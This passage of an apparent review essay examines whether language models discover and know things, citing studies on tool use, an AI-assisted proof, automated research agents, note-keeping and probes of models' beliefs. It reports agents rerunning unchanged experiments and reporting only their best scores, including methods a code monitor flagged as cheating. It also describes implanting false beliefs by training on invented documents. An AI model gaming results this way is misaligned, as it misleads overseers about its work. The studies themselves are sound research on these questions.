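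In one of their experiments, participants had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but only the teapot would help. Over a set of such problems, children aged three to seven picked the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 95%. Language models ranged from 8% to about 75%, although they did nearly as well as people when asked only which objects go together. In another experiment, children played with a virtual blicket machine that responded either to single blocks or only to pairs. They worked out which kind of machine they had from a few trials of their own choosing, while language models did poorly on a text version.

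The models in these experiments are long out of date, and the best of them already chose tools almost as well as the children. That task is also a rather narrow test of innovation, since it didn't require trying anything out. The blicket machine is a better test because the learner has to decide which blocks to put on it.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue more broadly that it is a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents at all. They describe them as a new technology for using information that other people have accumulated. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on their paper, compares models to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. A library contains a great deal that none of its readers know, but it never discovers anything. The comparison with a library seems fair for the garden chatbot when it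 passes on directions from web pages. But how people use a system doesn't settle what else it can do. A research assistant, for example, gives an employer access to what other people have written and may also make discoveries.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) agree that human data is not enough but expect systems to move beyond it. They point out that a system trained on expert opinion from a thousand years ago would have explained physical events in theological terms, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it. They object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action before its results are known, since someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than someone who has only read it. They cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs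 written by people and then generated a hundred million more by trying out steps in a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton's argument is about where feedback comes from, so it doesn't count against language models as such. A model that runs experiments and receives the results can be corrected by them, which isn't possible in pretraining.

### Using a map and making one

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) argues that a model's flexible use of its knowledge doesn't show that it could acquire more. If any two of six places may be joined by a passage, there are 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 possible passages, and so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible maps. Two systems that store the same correct map and search it by the same procedure can both tell whether one place is reachable from another and find the shortest route, even one that the mapmaker never thought of.

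Now both systems receive fifteen reports about a different set of passages between the six places, one report for each pair. The first system writes the reports into a new map, while the second keeps its old one. The reports determine the new map completely, so the second system has the information it needs but no procedure for using it. No test on the old map could have revealed this difference, because both systems give the same answer to every question about that map.

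Wu's other example is about finding which of six rules determines whether a device belongs to a category. Each device either has or lacks a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, so there are sixteen possible combinations. The table shows what each rule implies about two of the devices.

| Rule | Device with gate, shield and charge | Device with trigger and gate only |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and charge | Out | Out |
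| Trigger or gate, with charge | In | Out |
| Trigger without shield | Out | In |
| Trigger or gate, without shield | Out | In |
| Charge without shield | Out | Out |
| At least two of trigger, gate and charge | In | In |

If a learner finds out that the first device is in the category and the second is not, only the second rule is left, and the learner can classify the other fourteen devices without seeing them. Another system might adopt any of the rules when someone states it but be unable to work one out from examples. A third might eliminate rules well when someone supplies the examples, but always ask about the device with no features when it has to choose. All six rules exclude that device, so the answer never eliminates any of them.

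Wu therefore separates five kinds of evidence.

| What a study establishes | What it supports | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations | Recognising it in presentations of that kind | Learning to recognise something new |
| It applies a rule or map that it has | Answering questions within the rule's or map's scope, including untested ones | Finding the rule or making the map |
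| It repeatedly learns rules that someone states | Learning from statements | Learning from examples |
| It repeatedly learns rules from sufficient examples | Learning from examples | Choosing which examples to look for |
| It keeps what it learned across an interruption | Using it again under similar conditions | Keeping more, or for longer |

The experiments on Othello-GPT belong in the second row. They show that the trained network uses an internal representation of the board, but they don't show that it could work out the rules of another game.

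Wu proves only that one ability doesn't entail another. The second system fails to make maps because Wu defined it that way. This is acceptable in an argument about entailment, though it would undermine an argument that real models can't learn. A particular language model may well have both abilities. Wu also notes that most people learn their concepts from instruction, without repeating the discoveries behind them, and nobody concludes that they don't understand those concepts.

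The reverse can also happen, where a model finds a rule but fails to apply it. In 2024 Linlu Qiu and colleagues gave language models examples that followed a hidden rule. The models proposed rules, a separate program tested them against the examples, and the models revised them. The models were very good at proposing rules, but often made mistakes when applying their own rules to new cases. Wu discusses a similar procedure for ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of grids illustrate a rule. A model writes candidate programs, and a computer runs them to see which ones reproduce the examples. Wu credits a solution to the whole procedure, since the model didn't do the checking alone.

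### A proof that nobody had written down

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was still unproved when all current language models finished training. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. No text contained the proof, so Claude can't have retrieved it.

Alpöge steered the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in a simpler mathematical setting and then moved the search to another, where it might be possible to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that the process took months of repeated, expert-guided work.

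The third contributor was Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. The proof was about 17 million lines long. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors, that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker also accepted them. People still had to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Lean also doesn't explain the proof. Rubinstein's guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still left thirteen steps to prove in ordinary mathematical terms.

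Finding a proof can count as finding something out even if the proof only draws out consequences of accepted mathematics, because human mathematicians find things out the same way. Someone who thinks that models only apply what people know might compare the proof to the new routes that Wu's first two systems find on an old map. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres also cites, says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. But a route planner has a procedure that is certain to find the route, and nobody had a practical procedure for finding this proof.

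The proof therefore refutes the claim that a trained system can only hold what people had already written down. It is weaker evidence against the view of Farrell and colleagues, who could reply that an expert used a powerful tool. That reply is less convincing for the 377 results OpenAI released in October 2026, since most of them came from a single prompt, according to the report Torres cites.

### Finding out what an experiment will show

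Mathematicians can prove a theorem without observing anything, but most of what people want to know depends on what happens in the world. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find, by experiment, ways of training small language models to stop bad behaviour such as deceiving people or agreeing with whatever a user believes.

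Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read what had been tried, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote a short paper describing the best one. The system froze the paper before the agent saw any results, so the agent couldn't change its hypothesis afterwards to fit them. A monitor checked the code for rule-breaking, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. On each test, the score was

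share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A method that raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five tests. For example, shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would give (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 0.27. A method that closed none of the gap on one test would score zero overall.

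The agents made steady progress on all ten problems. Their top methods also improved the models' scores on tests that the agents never saw, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it did.

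Most of the methods adapted published ones. On the problem of excessive agreement, 98% of them trained the model on its own better answers, which is close to existing work. This supports Yiu and colleagues to the extent that the ideas came from people. But the agents had to learn from their own experiments, not the literature, which version would work on a particular small model, and on some problems they gave up one type of training when another did better. They also learned from one another. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum on which the agents shared results, the share of the gap closed on one problem fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they ran each condition only once. The agents seem to have combined imitation with discovery, as human scientists do.

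*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a harder test, in which agents had to invent a training technique better than a strong existing one. Researchers had recently published such a technique, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes, but too late for it to be in the training data of the two models in the main test. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, while Claude Fable 5's did not improve performance. Sol's figure rises to 35% if we ignore how much its technique slowed training, but Sol seems to have got even this gain by copying earlier methods.

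The agents in both studies received measured results, so feedback alone doesn't explain why Chen and colleagues' agents did so much better than Epoch's. A more likely reason is that they had less to invent. They started with untreated models and a literature full of possible remedies, while Epoch's agents had to beat a method that was already good. Having the right idea wasn't enough either, since two newer models had evidently read about the human technique during training and neither fully matched it. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

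The agents also had trouble telling a discovery from a lucky result. Both models in Epoch's main test reran nearly identical training and reported the better scores. Suppose a method has no effect, but its measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the average. If an agent reports only that run, the apparent improvement will disappear when someone else tries the method. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved rerunning an unchanged method to get a better score. Even without cheating, an agent's best score is somewhat inflated if it is the best of about 150, so the tests that the agents never saw are more convincing evidence.

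Many questions have no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on hard-to-judge questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors judged the results and rejected both. So the evidence that trained systems can find things out is strongest where a program can check the answer, and two cases are too few to show how far the ability extends beyond that.

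### What holds a discovery, and for how long

When a model finds something out, it is not obvious what should get the credit for knowing it. There are at least three candidates.

| Candidate | What changes during the discovery | What remains when the session ends |
|---|---|---|
| The model with fixed weights | Its internal activity | Nothing new |
| The model in training | Its weights | The changed weights |
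| The model with its notes and a checker | Its notes, programs and recorded results | Whatever the notes preserve |

A model with fixed weights can still learn in context. Wu cites 2023 work by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showing that small networks can carry out the equivalent of gradient descent on examples in their input. But a fresh copy of the Claude model that worked on the Riemann hypothesis would not know the proof unless someone gave it the files, even if it could find the proof again with the same guidance.

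In reinforcement learning, a system's discoveries can change its own weights, as when AlphaProof learned from its successful proofs. In Chen and colleagues' study, by contrast, one network did the research and another network's weights changed. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than fifty sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on the best set improved Opus's behaviour but didn't teach Opus which data works best, a finding that was in the records of Sonnet's experiments.

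The agents in these studies could build on their results because they had notes. Each of Chen and colleagues' agents began every round in a fresh session and read a file of what it had already tried. Notes also helped four agents to finish the video game Minecraft in October 2026. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put the agents in a randomly generated world and told them to defeat the dragon at the end of the game. The agents wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and succeeded after 27 hours. People have written a great deal about Minecraft, so the agents probably knew from pretraining which steps to take. But nobody had written down where the underground stronghold was in that world, so the agents had to find it by exploring. It would be hard to say which of the four knew the way there, since they shared a memory and told one another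 what they had found.

A board game provides a more controlled test of whether practice leaves anything behind. Epoch AI had models play Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card game with 21 possible objectives, ten times in a row, with notes as their only means of keeping specific lessons once a session's record grew too long and had to be condensed. As Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains, the measure of learning is

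learning score = best of the last two games out of ten − best of two games with no practice

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that models' scores stayed flat even over thirty games. The models rarely tried different decks of cards, although the choice of deck could double the best possible score. When Epoch gave them a strategy guide by an experienced player, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives. In Wu's terms, the models could learn from statements something they had failed to learn by playing.

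That changed within months. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports substantial improvement by Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison with people is rough, because Epoch measured people's learning by comparing their first two games with their last two, and they may have played the early games less seriously. Still, current models can learn from experience, at least in this game.

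Philosophers were asking whether a person knows what is in their notebook before the question arose for models. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember, including the address of a museum. They argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for others. He always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what is written in it. Critics reply that, until he looks it up, Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. On either view, the notebook itself knows nothing, and neither does the Okayama guidebook.

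If Clark and Chalmers are right, a model together with its notes can know what it found in an earlier session, provided it reliably consults the notes and they guide what it does. A file would then meet Piccinini and Hetherington's requirement that a knower store traces of a fact. But some models' notes would fail Clark and Chalmers's test. An outside audit of the board-game experiment in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes uncorrected and often filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. Such an agent might discover in its third game that a certain deck works well, but no longer know this by its ninth.

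## Whether a system's words, choices and internal states agree

An agent with muddled notes may have lost by its ninth game what it discovered in its third. But someone who can't think of an actor's name may still know it. She can often say which letter it starts with, she would recognize it in a list, and hearing its first sound often brings it back. Roger Brown and David McNeill studied this tip-of-the-tongue state experimentally in 1966. One leading explanation is that the link between a word's meaning and its sound has weakened, so the speaker has the meaning but can't retrieve the word.

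Knowledge that guides action should show in more than one way. Someone who knows that the garden closes at five will say so however the question is worded, and will also turn down a plan to meet there at 5:30. If a chatbot gives the right time but recommends the plan, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have it but fail to use it. Human forgetting suggests a way to distinguish these cases. A person who temporarily forgets a name can recover it with a little time, or with a hint too small to teach the name to anyone who never knew it.

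### Answers that a model holds but does not give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for answers of this kind in three small language models. They used about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and added the right answer if the model had never produced it. Then they ranked the answers, either by the probability that the model would give them or by the score of a linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score for each ranking was

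knowledge = share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer ranks higher

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of giving it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
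| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking by probability puts "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so it scores 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. Across all the questions, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best ranking based on the model's outputs, with a gap of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

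The models therefore contained the information, but Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether the models used it. When they asked Gemma whether each answer about the bus was correct, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability of being right. A person with a name on the tip of her tongue would at least recognise it. In this case only the probe distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, which is a poor basis for saying that the model knew it.

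Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including much larger ones, by their behaviour alone. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they first gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. They called the fact encoded if the model could usually supply it. They then asked four questions about the fact without the article, using two wordings and two directions. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and another which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it usually got all four right.

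GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without written reasoning and 11–12% with it. In models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those it hadn't encoded. None of the questions needs several steps of deduction, so the reasoning probably helped the models find what they had stored, much as someone might recover an actor's name by thinking about the film. Models also had more trouble with questions in the reverse direction, but not when they could choose the answer from a list, so they could recognise answers that they couldn't recall. The measure of encoding is more doubtful, because a hundred words of context is a large hint, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from the context.

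A smaller hint is closer to the case of the forgotten name. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. Among answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in each of 16 models. But even one token can be enough to guess from. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris without knowing it.

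To test whether the hint reminds a model of the answer or supplies information about it, Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer. They gave each model both the right start and the start of the other question's answer, matched for how likely the model was to begin with them. Models continued the right start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This preference is modest, so the hint probably works partly by supplying information. Runs without any hint give better evidence of reminding. When Llama 3.1 8B could reason first, it got the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected.

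### One number behind many answers

Goldstein and Levinstein thought instability might be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder test for such instability in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) by asking whether one number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict a model's answers to many prompts about the same case.

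The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and forecast whether one group would have a higher average result than the other.

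There were 16 prompts for each case. Three asked for a probability, as a number, in words or as one of five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the threshold to the model, and the other twelve stated or implied one. For instance, a prompt might tell the model to screen anyone with at least a 20% chance of disease, or to treat missing a case as four times as bad as screening a healthy person. Another might offer a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. All three give a threshold of 20%, because 4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8.

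For each decision, Smolin and Wilder fitted a curve that relates the degree of belief, *z*, to the chance that the model says yes. It can be written as

log-odds of yes = β × (log-odds of *z* − log-odds of τ)

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]. The threshold τ is the degree of belief at which the model says yes half the time, and β measures how sharply its choice depends on the belief. If τ is 0.2 and β is 4, a model with a degree of belief of 0.1 recommends screening 4% of the time, and one with a degree of belief of 0.3 does so 90% of the time.

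After fitting the curves to some of the cases, the study tested them on new ones. It inferred *z* from the three likelihood judgements to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions to predict the judgements. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and R² was between 0.6 and 0.9. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

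This result is nontrivial because Smolin and Wilder allowed only simple curves that always rise. If the curves could take any shape, a single number could describe any behaviour, because each value of *z* could stand for a whole list of unrelated answers. With rising curves, a model that is readier to bet that a player is a werewolf must also be readier to vote that player out. A model that bet on one impression and voted on another would need at least two numbers. Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two numbers and another with more flexible rising curves, and neither predicted noticeably better.

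The curves also predicted decisions on a new type of prompt. Smolin and Wilder fitted them to two domains and two ways of implying a threshold, then tested them on decisions that involved the third of each. For the strongest models, R² was still roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Weaker models lost more accuracy, partly because they applied different thresholds to equivalent decisions, often requiring a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to recommend the equivalent action. Such a model may have one belief about the patient and apply it inconsistently. In the strongest models the thresholds were nearly the same, and the stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

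Beliefs also changed during reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning, but those still had some predictive value. Two conversations with one model can therefore involve different beliefs about the same patient, and someone who combines answers from both may find an inconsistency that isn't present in either conversation.

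The study doesn't show what happens inside the models. The prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model might calculate a probability each time and compare it with the threshold, without storing the number in any lasting state. A crude rule, such as treating the disease as likely in anyone over 65, could also produce consistent answers. Neither possibility would trouble an interpretationist, for whom it matters only that the belief predicts the behaviour. But a consistent belief can be false, so the results are stronger evidence that models have beliefs than that they have knowledge.

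### Choices and the reasons given for them

A model's choices can be predictable even when its account of them is wrong. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models from four families to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one version, the options were drugs with a low, medium or high level of efficacy, safety, durability and adherence. From each model's earlier choices, they estimated a weight for every attribute, so that

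contribution = weight × difference in level between the options

Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety and 0.7 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy (+1.2) and two levels better on durability (+1.4), while drug B is two levels better on safety (−1.8). The total is +0.8, so the model should choose A, and durability contributes most to that choice.

This method predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. But the attribute the model named matched the one with the largest inferred contribution only 61.0% of the time. In some of the mismatches, the top two contributions were close, as with durability and efficacy in the example. The named and inferred attributes differed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

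When the inferred attribute differed from the named one, Freedman and Toni removed one or the other from the descriptions to see which had more influence. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of 314 cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. The stated reason often influenced the choice, but it was usually not the main influence.

These mismatches are evidence against a model's self-knowledge, in this case its knowledge of why it chose, but not against its knowledge of the drugs. A chess player can likewise find good moves and explain them badly.

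### Answering a different question

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested whether models can keep track of what a user believes. In each prompt, the user states an attitude to a claim, such as believing it, and then asks whether they have that attitude. The right answer is always yes, even if the claim is false. Averaged over ten open-weight models, accuracy with "believe" was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "vaguely remember" the gap was 50 points, but with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

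The models' errors may come from checking whether the claim is true, rather than from an inability to tell what someone believes from what is true. In their written reasoning, the models often checked the claim without being asked. When Nguyen and Salim told them not to check facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and similar expressions. Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%.

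Since the right answer was always yes, an instruction that only made the models more likely to say yes would also have raised their scores. Another experiment controlled for this by reducing a model's attention to the claim while it answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging whether such claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. That model had therefore been answering the wrong question, but this explanation is less certain for the other nine, which showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

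### Definitions that a model can't apply

If someone defines a concept correctly, we usually assume they can apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption depends on people's misunderstandings affecting both how they define a concept and how they use it. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write it wrongly. If a language model's errors don't follow this pattern, its correct definition is much weaker evidence that it can apply the concept.

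"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40% when asked to edit one. When asked to judge whether something was an example, they were wrong just over a quarter of the time, compared with half for guessing.

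In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced words that didn't rhyme where the scheme required a rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme. This looks more like a failure of production than ignorance of the concept. Wrong judgements are harder to explain this way, because the model is given the example and can define the concept. They suggest that it has learned the textbook definition but not how to apply it.

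Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to judge examples they had produced themselves. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03. But o3-mini scored much worse, 0.66 on a similar scale, when it had to grade its own answers to new questions about a concept. All these models are long out of date. The study also had no human comparison group, so it can't show how often people who know the definitions would fail the same tasks.

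### Facts that researchers add by training

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared words, choices and internal states in a single study by giving models false beliefs. One of the 24 falsehoods was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tried stating the falsehood in the model's instructions, editing its weights directly, and training it further on 40,000 invented documents that took the falsehood for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

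The researchers then measured what they call belief depth. To see how far a belief spread, they gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that had received the falsehood through instructions or documents usually acted on it unless it was absurd, while models whose weights had been edited directly mostly did not.

Next they challenged the beliefs by telling each model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, and by having another model argue against it for four turns. Models given the falsehood in their instructions often gave it up, but those that had learned it from training documents mostly defended it. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference in a test on another model, Qwen3-32B.

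Finally, Slocum and colleagues used probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. After the model was trained on the documents, these probes usually classified the new falsehoods as true and the original facts as false. A stricter probe, designed to pick out the added falsehoods, detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones, such as false reports of recent events. They warn that detecting a falsehood doesn't necessarily show that the model disbelieves it, since the probe might be responding to a quirk of the invented documents.

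The beliefs were weakest where they contradicted basic science. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a passage stating it. The request to criticise may have led it to find fault, so a fair test would also include passages that state true laws. If the model accepted those, it would have information about the correct law that it used when criticising but not when calculating.

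Agreement between a model's words, choices and internal states is evidence of belief but not of knowledge, because all three can agree when the belief is false.

### When a mismatch counts against knowledge

A mismatch between a system's words, choices and internal states counts as a failure to express knowledge, not a lack of it, if it can be removed without giving the system any information about the fact. Extra time to reason can do this, and so can an instruction to answer the question the user asked. The more information a change provides, the weaker the case that the system already knew the fact. A correct answer after the system is given a hundred words of the original article is therefore weaker evidence than a correct answer after extra time to reason.

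The amount of help also matters because, on Stalnaker's account, someone who knows a fact can guide their actions by it. A model that recalls a fact after a few seconds of reasoning can do this in most situations, but a model can't do it at all if only a probe can find its right answer. Between these extremes, whether a model knows something may depend on the task. A model that takes a minute to recall a fact could use it to plan a visit, but not to warn someone who is about to step into the road.

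Conflicts count against knowledge when they persist after the system gets help, such as a request to check its work. Suppose a garden's chatbot correctly says the garden closes at five but recommends arriving at half past five. If it changes the plan when asked to check its work, it probably knew the closing time and failed to use it. If it defends the plan and now says the garden closes at seven, its first answer was probably tied to the wording of the question, and a visitor would be wrong to rely on it.
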